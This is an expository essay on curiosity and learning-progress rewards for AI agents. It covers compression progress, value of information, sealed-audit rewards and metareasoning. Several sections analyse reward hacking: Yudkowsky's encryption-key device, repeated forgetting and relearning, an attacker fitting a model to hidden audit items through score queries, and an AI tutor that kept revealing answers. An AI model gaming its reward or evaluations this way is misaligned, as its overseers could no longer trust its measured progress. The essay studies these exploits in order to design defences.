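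Measuring progress by changes in error works poorly when the learner is tracking a drifting number. A good learner keeps up with the drift, so its error stays about the same and the agent measures little progress, even though the error would grow if the learner stopped learning. Linke and colleagues therefore prefer to reward the amount of learning, and they recommend improving the learners before designing more complicated rewards. They argue that if an agent can detect that a learner is trying to predict noise, the learner should be able to use the same information to slow its learning.

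Autostep needs time to recognise noise, so the agent watched the random numbers for longer before losing interest in them. It also does not solve the units problem. If the agent recorded one number in millimetres instead of centimetres, the updates to its prediction would be ten times as large, and so would the reward. These tests gave every number its own learner with a single weight. In a neural network that shares its weights among many tasks, a large change in the weights could mean the agent has learned something new or overwritten something it already knew.

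## Can an agent earn the reward without learning anything worthwhile?

An agent can measure its progress accurately and still waste its time, because learning something worthless can produce a great deal of real progress. For example, learning the key to encrypted recordings can save an agent a huge number of bits, even if the key is useless for anything else.

Two critics of Schmidhuber's theory objected in 2009 that an agent can earn the reward without learning anything worthwhile. One of them, Steve Rayhawk, did so privately, and Looks (2010) published Rayhawk's example in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. An agent observes a string of 2n bits that a pseudorandom generator made from an n-bit seed. The agent finds no pattern, so it stores the whole string. Then it looks up the seed, keeps only the seed and the generator's code, and earns a reward of about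 n bits. A longer seed earns a larger reward, but Looks expects most people would find the exercise very uninteresting.

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the goal to program into an advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to him directly and recounted the exchange in a 2016 talk at Stanford, *The AI Alignment Problem*. According to the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Schmidhuber argued that science and art both help an agent compress what it observes. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would earn far more reward by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

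The stream inside Yudkowsky's device can be completely regular, such as an endless row of ones, so the agent can compress nearly all of it once it has the key. If the device encrypts a terabyte of ones with a 128-bit key, the agent saves nearly eight trillion bits when it gets the key. The device can then start again with a new key. It has to choose each key itself and hide it until the end, because an agent that already had the key could predict the stream and would earn nothing.

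The reward therefore depends on the order in which the data arrive. Finzi and colleagues show that order matters in general for observers with limited computation. Such an observer can predict the product of two large primes by multiplying if it sees the primes first, but if it sees the product first, it has to factor it to predict the primes. An agent that seeks compression progress has a reason to prefer the harder order. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber wants the agent to seek data that it can't yet compress but expects to compress after more learning, and an encrypted recording whose key is about to appear fits this description.

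### Three ways to count the cost

Looks argues that the size of the reward depends on how the agent measures the resources a program uses and which programs it can find. In an example that leaves out the generator's short code, the seed has 1,000 bits and the string has 2,000.

If running time is ignored, the agent can compress the string without being told the seed. It can store roughly the first 1,000 bits, which are enough to pick out one seed among 2^1000, and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits and then generates the rest of the string. This description is as short as the seed, so learning the seed doesn't shorten it.

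An agent could also add the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, as in Schmidhuber's second measure. Trying 2^1000 seeds at about 2,000 steps each then adds 1,011 bits. Looks concludes that the seed would save only an amount proportional to the logarithm of n, or about ten bits here. However, his total includes the search time but omits the 1,000 bits of the string that the search program has to store. Adding them brings the search program to about 2,011 bits, the same as storing the whole string and printing it. With the seed, the total is 1,000 bits plus 11 for running the generator once, so revealing the seed saves about 1,000 bits even under this measure.

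A real agent can't try 2^1000 seeds, so it has to store the whole string. It also saves about 1,000 bits when it gets the seed.

| What the agent counts | Cost without the seed (bits) | Cost with the seed (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Length plus logarithm of running time | 2,011 | 1,011 | 1,000 |
| Length, using only programs it can run in practice | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

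The logarithmic rule would remove the reward only if the agent could find the best program without any computation. That program contains the seed, so an agent that had it would gain nothing from seeing the seed again. Finzi and colleagues note that measures of this type therefore give a pseudorandom string a value close to the length of its seed. But the rule counts only the computation needed to run a program and leaves out the computation needed to find it. An agent without the seed would have to search through all the possibilities.

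By Finzi and colleagues' measure, running the generator in this example adds almost 1,000 bits of apparent randomness for an observer with limited computation, and revealing the seed removes them.

Schmidhuber's reward can be even larger than the values in the table, because it is calculated by running both programs on a history that includes the newest observation. If the newest observation is the seed, the limited agent's old program needs 3,000 bits for the string and the seed together, while the new program needs only 1,000, so the reward is 2,000 bits.

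### Is the agent's weakness to blame?

One reply is that the trick exposes the agent's limits more than a flaw in valuing compression. An agent with unlimited computation would work out the seed or key by itself, so it would immediately decode the output of Yudkowsky's device and find only a boring row of ones.

That is true, but Looks points out that the compression principle is meant for agents with limited computation. Schmidhuber gives the same reason for building curiosity into an agent, since a theoretically optimal learner could discover for itself when curiosity is useful. The reply therefore defends the principle only for agents that don't need it built in.

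Real discoveries also depend on the agent's limits. With enough computation, an agent could have found the law of gravity in its first records of falling apples, and being told the law later would not have surprised it. The law and the key both save bits because the agent couldn't find them sooner. The important difference is that the law also helps the agent predict the next apple, while a key the device uses only once helps with nothing else.

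The two critics also addressed different claims. Rayhawk's example counts against compression progress as an explanation of what people find interesting, and Yudkowsky's counts against it as a goal for a powerful AI. If revealed keys bore people, that supports Rayhawk, but it gives no reason to expect them to bore an AI with this goal.

Yudkowsky also argues that when people try to foresee what would maximise a goal, they tend to think of things they like, such as science and art, while an AI may search a much larger set of options. He warns that if designers forbid one bad strategy, such as using encryption devices, a more capable AI may find a similar one that they haven't forbidden.

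Schmidhuber's framework allows an agent to have other goals by adding its curiosity reward to a reward from the environment, and *Driven by Compression Progress* explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. But adding the two rewards offers little protection when a single key can yield a curiosity reward of trillions of bits. The designer would have to limit the curiosity reward or change what it measures.

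### Weighting data by importance

Looks proposes weighting each kind of data by its importance. Progress on a pseudorandom string would earn nothing, while progress on books or human faces would earn a reward. He considers this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. He also thinks it describes people better, because even abstract pursuits such as music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience.

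*OMNI* takes this approach, using a language model's judgements as the weights. In Crafter, the agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found that the judgements worked nearly as well as perfect ones. But the tasks came with plain English descriptions, which raw data lack.

It is harder to assign a weight to data that nobody can read yet. If the weight depends on what the data turn out to contain, Yudkowsky's device could encrypt a book, even one the agent had already read many times, and the agent would earn a full reward for decrypting it. If the weight depends on how the data look at first, the agent will ignore the device, but also a letter in an unknown script.

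### Progress on a sealed audit

Another remedy is to reward progress only if it shows up on data that the agent didn't choose. Mittal and Gupta analyse a reward of this kind, based on a sealed audit. After each update, the agent receives:

reward = audit loss before the update − audit loss after the update

The reward is signed, so the agent pays a penalty if its audit loss rises. To find the total reward, write the successive losses as E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on up to E_T:

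(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

When the rewards are added up, every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The agent's total reward therefore equals its overall improvement on the audit, whatever it did along the way. If the loss can't fall below some minimum, the total reward can't exceed the starting loss minus that minimum.

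Schmidhuber's rewards also add up to a simple total, but over a history that keeps growing. Each new observation adds bits that the agent can later save. An agent with an encryption device can keep adding data that take many bits to encode and then reducing that number, so its total reward has no limit. A fixed audit removes this source of reward.

Mittal and Gupta describe their reward as resistant to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone tries to maximise it. They verified the core of their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

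In practice, an audit has to use a limited number of test items, whose average loss differs somewhat from the true average. Suppose the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach. The total measured improvement can then exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, because the test items may overstate the first loss by Δ and understate the last by Δ, but the errors in between cancel. If Δ is 0.1 and the true loss stays at 2.0, the measured loss might start at 2.1 and end at 1.9. The agent would earn 0.2 without improving, but it couldn't earn more than that, however many steps it took.

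How large Δ is depends on how many models the agent could reach. For N possible models and m randomly chosen test items, with probability at least 1 − δ:

Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / (2m))

R is the largest possible loss, which was about 4.6 in the experiments. With 1,000 possible models, 512 test items and 95% confidence, Δ is at most 0.47, so the agent could earn up to 0.94 in undeserved reward. Using a hundred times as many items would reduce that limit to 0.094. In a test with a limited set of models, the measured Δ shrank at close to the predicted rate, roughly halving whenever the number of items quadrupled.

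The formula is of little use for large neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 512 test items, the formula limits Δ to about 680, which is too high to be useful because the loss itself can't exceed 4.6. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the guarantee becomes empty if the agent can reach a model that has memorised the test items. To get a useful limit for a neural network, a designer would need evidence that training can reach only a much smaller range of models.

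Mittal and Gupta also prove that an audit limits what the agent can earn from randomness. With log loss, the expected loss equals the source's entropy, or irreducible uncertainty, plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The divergence can't be negative, so the expected loss can't fall below the entropy. Suppose the audit consists of fair coin tosses and the agent begins by giving heads a probability of 90%. Its expected loss is 1.20 nats, and the entropy is 0.69. The agent can earn at most 0.51 nats by correcting its mistake, and it earns nothing more from the coin after that.

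### Getting paid to forget

The cancellation works only if the agent pays for getting worse. Suppose its audit loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, back to 2.0, and down to 1.5 again:

| Change in audit loss | Signed reward | Reward if getting worse costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2.0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The agent has improved by only 0.5, but without the penalty it earns 1. It could earn another 0.5 each time it forgot and relearned the same material. If the reward were the absolute change in loss, the agent would earn 1.5, because it would also be rewarded for forgetting.

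Mittal and Gupta tested this by moving a model back and forth between states. The signed rewards, which count losses of skill as negative, added up to −0.07 on average, matching the model's slight overall decline. When they ignored the losses, the rewards added up to 1.42 on average, and this total was higher than the signed one in all 20 runs.

Learning agents can repeatedly forget and relearn the same task. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained to cross a grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the first task fell to 10% or less, and repeated the process. The agent reliably forgot and relearned the first task each time. If it were rewarded only for rises in its success rate on that task, it would receive about 0.7 per round. In some runs,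 the agent took longer to forget as training went on, so the reward would accumulate more slowly, while in others the cycle stayed fairly regular. The researchers decided when to switch tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would seek out such cycles for a reward.

Colas and colleagues used absolute progress to draw their robot back to skills it was forgetting. A signed audit reward also gives an agent a reason to recover a lost skill, because relearning earns back the reward it lost by forgetting. If the audit covers every skill, the agent is penalized for whatever training caused the forgetting as well. Rewarding only new record scores would also stop an agent from earning reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning a skill, but it would earn nothing for regaining a skill until it beat its old record.

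### Choosing or memorising the test

The guarantee also fails if the agent can choose which data it measures its progress on. It can then forget things without losing reward, as the agent that deleted its garden recordings did.

In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, progress measured on the agent's own training data added up to about 29 or 30, while progress on the sealed audit was only 0.72 to 0.74. The gap was just as large when the training data had no deliberate bias as when it had a moderate one, so most of the gap probably doesn't come from selecting favourable data. Each update improves the model on the data it has just used, and this measure doesn't subtract what the model forgets about earlier data. With the strongest bias, the agent's performance on the audit got slightly worse.

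An agent that trains directly on the test items can memorise them. With a test set of only 24 items, measured progress was 2.39, but performance on new items worsened by 1.50.

Hiding the test items may not be enough if the agent can see its scores. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker that proposed 8,000 changes to a model and received only a score for each on the same 200 hidden items. By keeping the changes that happened to raise the score, the attacker could fit the model to those items. The model's measured progress exceeded its progress on new data by 3.24, about twice the permitted limit of 2Δ = 1.64, and the attack broke this limit in all 20 runs. It also succeeded in every run with up to 800 hidden items, but never with 3,200 or more.

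They then tested four ways of releasing less information:

| How the audit releases scores | Excess over progress on new data |
|---|---|
| Exact score on the same 200 items every time | 3.24 |
| Score on a fresh random sample of items each time | 1.37 |
| Ladder, which releases a new score only after a clear improvement | 0 |
| Rounded scores | 0 |
| A single release | 0 |

All four kept the excess below 1.64, although an agent could still get most of the permitted false reward when fresh samples were used. Withholding information also makes learning harder for an honest agent. If scores are rounded to the nearest 0.1, an agent that improves by 0.01 at a time will usually receive no reward for its latest step. An agent that receives only one score at the end of training can't use it to decide what to study next.

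Even with a perfectly sealed audit, an agent can earn reward for improvements that don't produce more correct answers. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly but claims to be 99% sure every time. Its average log loss is 1.39 nats. If it lowers its confidence to 70%, the loss falls to 0.61, although its answers stay the same. Mittal and Gupta confirmed that adjusting a model's confidence in this way changes its log loss without affecting its accuracy. The improvement is real, because people and programs can rely on better-calibrated probabilities, but the model hasn't gained a new skill.

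### How the audit performed

Mittal and Gupta also used the audit to decide what a model should study. The model practised 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and eight kinds that were purely random. At each step, a bandit algorithm similar to EXP3 chose a kind of puzzle, trained the model on new examples, and used the change in audit loss as its reward. The methods it was compared with used the same algorithm with a different reward, except for three simple schedules that used no reward. The table gives average results over 20 runs of 5,000 training steps. Accuracy is the share of relevant grid cells that the model filled in correctly.

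| How the puzzles were chosen | Accuracy | Share of training spent on random puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only learnable puzzles (ideal) | 0.391 | 0% |
| Signed audit progress | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Each kind in turn | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

Audit progress gave the best accuracy of any method that wasn't told which puzzles were learnable. Its lead over uniform choice was only 0.011, but even the ideal schedule led by only 0.015. Mittal and Gupta describe audit progress's lead as narrow and regard the smaller share of its time spent on random puzzles as the more robust advantage. However, ICM spent even less time on random puzzles, and its accuracy was well below that of uniform choice.

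Avoiding noise probably explains only a small part of the audit method's lead. Removing the random puzzles entirely and spreading practice over the rest raised accuracy by 0.015. The audit method cut the random puzzles' share of practice by only about three percentage points, an eighth as much as removing them did, but achieved nearly three quarters of that gain. It probably gained more from dividing its time well among the learnable puzzles.

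The comparison also favours the audit method somewhat. Every method's score came from sealed test puzzles, but only the audit method received feedback from puzzles of that kind during training. RND, ICM and prediction error had only the training examples. The result therefore shows that held-out test data can help an agent choose what to study, but not how a learning-progress reward would compare with a rival that had the same information.

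### Would a sealed audit stop the key trick?

Mittal and Gupta's reward seems to remove the incentive to build Yudkowsky's device, though they don't discuss encrypted data. Suppose the designer chooses kitchen and garden recordings for an audit before the agent starts. Learning the key to a terabyte of encrypted recordings doesn't help the agent predict what happens in a kitchen or garden, so the agent earns nothing for it. If the audit included recordings encrypted with the same key, the agent would earn a reward, but the key would then be useful for data the agent hadn't chosen.

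However, the audit treats real discoveries outside it in the same way. An agent that worked out how tides follow the moon would earn no more than for learning a key, unless the discovery also helped it predict the kitchen or the garden. In effect, a sealed audit is a version of Looks's importance weights. Everything outside the audit has a weight of zero, and the weight of everything inside depends on how often it appears. Someone still has to decide in advance what is worth learning, although curiosity is most useful when nobody knows this yet. Mittal and Gupta caution that a good score doesn't show that the audit covers everything its designers care about, or that the agent is safe.

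A designer could add new recordings to the audit from time to time. The agent would have to compare its old and new models on the same version of the audit, and each new version would allow up to another 2Δ of false reward. If the new recordings came from the agent's surroundings, the agent could fill those surroundings with encrypted data, wait for the designer to collect some, and then obtain the keys. The designer would have to control where the new recordings came from as well as keep the recordings secret.

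An agent may also keep using a trick after it stops earning extra reward. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives an example with AI tutors. An earlier method rewarded a tutor when a simulated student could solve the problem they had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view. The easiest way to earn the reward was to tell the student the answer, much like revealing a key. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a new version of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written. Telling the answer no longer increased the reward, but a tutor trained with this test alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. They explain that the habit persisted because it didn't reduce the reward either. They therefore added a penalty for giving away the solution or saying anything false, as judged by another language model.

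Good teachers gradually reduce their help and set independent work. The tutor also stopped doing this during training, because its reward covered a single conversation and the benefits appear only later. An agent rewarded for progress on a sealed audit could likewise give up useful habits whose benefits the audit doesn't measure.

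## When is learning worth its cost?

A delivery robot that spends an hour learning has an hour less for delivering parcels, even if all its progress is real. Learning also uses battery charge, memory and computation. Whether it is worthwhile depends on whether progress is valuable in itself or only for what it lets the robot do.

### Why build curiosity in?

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber accepts that the real goal of many agents is to solve problems set from outside, and that a theoretically optimal learner wouldn't need built-in curiosity.

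Schmidhuber replies that proofs of optimality ignore constant factors. An algorithm that takes a billion times as long as another can still count as equally good, provided the factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem. A real machine has limited speed, so a factor this large can determine whether it ever finishes. External rewards are also very rare in many realistic environments, which leaves the agent with little evidence that curiosity helps. He therefore wants designers to build curiosity in, so that the agent doesn't waste computation on discovering its value.

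In Burda and colleagues' maze, the agents without curiosity never reached the goal, so they could not learn from success that exploring was worthwhile.

Schmidhuber states as his main assumption that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve external problems faster. He ignores the possibility that curiosity may harm the agent.

Knowledge that takes no effort or risk to acquire does no harm to an agent acting alone, since the agent can always ignore it. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *What You Earn from What You Learn* that remembering more can hurt a player in a two-player game, but not someone who decides alone. The problem for a lone agent is that it may damage itself while exploring, or use up time and energy it needed for something else.

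### What an observation is worth

The value of information, a measure that decision theorists developed in the 1950s and 1960s, counts an observation only by how much it improves a decision:

value of information = expected value of the best action after observing − expected value of the best action without observing

The first term is an average over everything the agent might observe. *Value* can mean money if the agent is indifferent to risk. Otherwise, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, researchers have used either the increase in expected utility or the most the agent should pay for the information.

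Suppose a robot has to cross a river. The bridge is open half the time. Taking it is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, while a detour is always worth 0.7. The bridge is worth 0.5 on average, so a robot that doesn't know whether it is open will take the detour.

The robot can look at one of two things before it decides. A traffic light shows whether the bridge is open, which is one bit of information. A neon sign repeats a fixed sequence of 1,000 flashes, each red or blue. The robot at first considers every sequence equally likely, so learning the right one gives it 1,000 bits.

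| What the robot learns | Information gain | Best choice | Expected value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | Detour | 0.70 | – |
| The sign's sequence | 1,000 bits | Detour | 0.70 | 0 |
| Whether the bridge is open | 1 bit | Bridge if open, otherwise detour | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Even a single source can become more valuable while providing fewer bits. If the bridge is open 70% of the time, the light provides only 0.88 bits, but the light's value rises to 0.21. The two routes are now equally good on average, so the robot has more to gain from finding out which is better today.

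### Learnable trivia

The neon sign is trivial but learnable, and it passes every test of progress. The robot's loss falls from one bit per flash to zero and stays there, so the sign isn't noise. The robot's predictions also hold for flashes it hasn't seen, so a sealed audit of scenes from the same street would confirm the improvement. Storing the repeated sequence once instead of ten times saves about 9,000 bits. If the robot seeks progress, it will study the sign and ignore the traffic light. Weighting data by importance would prevent this only if someone had already decided that neon signs don't matter.

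Trivia can matter later. Suppose learning the sequence takes time worth 0.05 to the robot, and would gain it 0.3 if a later job depended on the sign. Learning it is then worthwhile if the chance of such a job is greater than one in six. The value of information can include its effect on future decisions, but the agent has to estimate how likely those decisions are. An agent that remembers only what changes its decisions has to make the same estimate. Schmidhuber's assumption is in effect that the regularities an agent finds will usually be useful enough to justify learning them.

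Berker and colleagues consider all possible payoffs, so they don't have to estimate future ones. They measure the largest factor by which extra information could multiply an agent's expected payoff, provided no payoff is negative. In their example, a buyer can't tell a good used car from a bad one, and both are equally likely. If buying a good car and declining a bad one are each worth 1, and the other outcomes are worth 0, the buyer averages 0.5 without an inspection and 1 with it. The inspection doubles the expected payoff, and no other nonnegative payoffs would give a larger factor.

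A small factor guarantees that the information can never help much, which is useful when nobody knows the agent's future tasks, but a large factor doesn't show that the information will help. For example, the traffic light and the neon sign both score 2 for a robot with two routes, because the payoff of each route could in principle depend on the sign. The measure is also hard to compute. Deciding whether perfect information reaches a given factor is NP-complete, although Berker and colleagues give a fast method for agents that confuse only a few situations at a time.

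### Adding progress to other rewards

A simple compromise is to reward the agent for both:

total reward = external reward + β × learning progress

The weight β sets how much progress counts relative to external reward. In Schmidhuber's plain sum, β is 1. If β is 0.001 per bit, learning the neon sign's sequence gives the robot as much reward as crossing an open bridge. If β is 0.0001, learning the sequence gives 0.1, which is less than the traffic light's value of 0.15. Learning two such signs would still give more than the light.

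A small weight β on learning progress is most useful when external rewards are rare. Until the robot finds one, its actions differ only in how much progress they bring, so even a tiny β can guide it. After that, the external reward can dominate. But β gives useful and useless progress the same weight, and if exploring carries a penalty, a tiny β may not be enough to outweigh it.

### The Artificial Agency Program

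Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes to build agents that seek learning progress but pay for the resources they use. The agent maximises:

J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × ( r(t) − λ_O C_O(t) − λ_E C_E(t) − λ_C C_C(t) − λ_M C_M(t) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's time steps, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount that can give later steps less weight. Each λ is the price of one resource, and r(t) is learning progress. The four costs are:

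- **C_O:** taking in observations, such as the amount of sensor data
- **C_E:** acting, such as the energy a movement uses
- **C_C:** computation, including both thinking and learning
- **C_M:** maintaining memory

The agent calculates r(t) by comparing two versions of its model, one update apart, on the same stretch of observations. It subtracts the newer version's loss from the older version's. Both versions predate these observations, so neither can have memorised them. But the agent's actions influence what it observes, so this is not a fully independent test. A comparison over a single update may also be noisy.

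Penalizing resource use discourages learning that needs many resources, but it doesn't exclude trivia that needs few. If the resource penalty is equivalent to 200 bits for learning the neon sign and half a bit for checking the traffic light, their net scores are 800 and 0.5. The objective also has no separate term for external reward, so whether such an agent would be useful depends on how closely learning progress correlates with usefulness.

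Csaky's first hypothesis is that, for agents with limited resources, changes that increase learning progress also tend to increase useful control over the environment, and vice versa, across a substantial range of tasks. He expects exceptions, including environments where prediction takes few resources but is irrelevant.

One of his measures of control is empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can convey to its later observations. A switch that reliably opens or closes the bridge gives the robot one bit. A remote control for 1,024 television channels, each showing a different picture, gives it ten bits, so this measure can favour trivia too. A test of the hypothesis would also need to measure control over things that matter to the task.

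The hypothesis would fail if agents got better at prediction but gained no control on key tasks, or if they gained control by exploiting something that made their predictions worse. Csaky lists these results as either refutations or boundary cases. Researchers would therefore have to choose the key tasks beforehand, or they could dismiss any failure as a boundary case.

Csaky also suggests that if an agent has to keep operating, and its actions, memory and updates use limited resources, these constraints alone may push it towards better prediction, without any reward for learning progress. This could weaken the case for building curiosity in. Evidence against the hypothesis would be agents that simply do less as their actions, memory and updates use more resources.

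Csaky's program is a research agenda, and he reports no experiments. He plans to start with small grid worlds in which researchers can adjust the agent's sensors, noise and available actions. In *4 month proof of concept for curiosity driven agents*, a funding appeal on the research funding site Manifund, he proposes a small evaluation on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. No tests of the program appear to have been published since the agenda came out in February 2026.

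### The cost of monitoring

Csaky also predicts that an agent that keeps deciding whether to observe, act or think will do better than one that follows a fixed schedule with the same total budget. If it can't beat a well-tuned schedule, he would conclude that making these decisions uses too much of the budget.

Measuring learning progress also takes resources. An agent that spends 20% of its time on it has to learn 25% faster during the other 80% to learn as much as it would have without measuring. Keeping a running record of errors, as the IAC robots did, takes little computation, but testing two models on an entire history can take more computation than the learning itself.

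Reasoning about which computations to perform is known as metareasoning. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the theory and used it to control a program that played the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition:

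value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

Both terms include any further computations the agent would make. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this principle to language models.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the bridge is worth 0.15, so if each computation costs 0.01, the robot should perform at most 15 on average. The robot may still be right to perform more on rare occasions when the evidence stays evenly balanced.

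Finding the best policy is usually too difficult, so agents often consider only the next computation. Hay and colleagues show that agents using this shortcut tend to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. Suppose the traffic light is broken, but the robot can ask passers-by, who are each independently right 65% of the time. One report that the bridge is open raises its probability from 50% to 65%. The detour is still better, so asking seems worthless if the robot considers only one report. Two such reports raise the probability to 78%, which is enough to change the route. Being able to ask two people is worth about 0.02 before subtracting the cost of asking.

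This supports part of Schmidhuber's case. A robot rewarded for information gain would expect to gain about 0.07 bits from the first report, so it would have a reason to ask for it even though that report alone can't change its route. Rewarding progress can lead an agent to take steps that help only in combination, if the progress is towards something useful.

Deciding how long to think also takes time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, include this in a simple model of an agent whose answer improves quickly at first and then levels off:

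net value = 1 − e^(−kt) − c × (t + d)

Here t is the time the agent spends on the problem, k is how quickly its answer improves, c is the value lost per second of delay, and d is the time it takes to choose t. The best choice of t is ln(k/c)/k. If k is 0.1, c is 0.04 and d is 0.01 seconds, the agent should spend 9.16 seconds on the problem, for a net value of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, it should spend only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. If choosing t also took one second, the net value would be about −0.06, and the agent should skip the problem.

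Horvitz and Breese conclude that an agent should sometimes do little or no metareasoning. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) likewise argues that perfect metareasoning can do worse than none, because an agent with a good basic method may reach the same answer without it. A moderate amount can do better than either. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, found that crude estimates of the value of information greatly reduced computation with little loss of reward. An agent may therefore do well with a rough measure of its progress, as long as errors in that measure don't often lead it to choose the wrong task.

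People may avoid most of the work of calculating whether something is worth learning. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental strategy as the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the time and mental resources it uses. They propose that evolution, development and learning have already solved this problem for most everyday decisions, often by supplying a simple rule. A drive to seek learning progress could be one of these rules, since following it takes much less effort than calculating everything that knowledge might be good for.

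Such a rule can still be wrong in an unfamiliar setting. Lieder and Griffiths expect people's strategies to be imperfect and cite evidence that people gather too much information before making simple perceptual judgements. A robot has no evolutionary history to fit its curiosity to its surroundings, so its designer has to.

What counts as a good fit depends on the robot's purpose. Icard (2023) explains in *Resource Rationality* that this kind of analysis can identify the best way for an agent to proceed only after someone has specified the agent's limits and what makes an outcome good. Learning the neon sign's sequence is a waste of time for a robot that delivers parcels, but it is part of the job for a robot that catalogues the city's signs.
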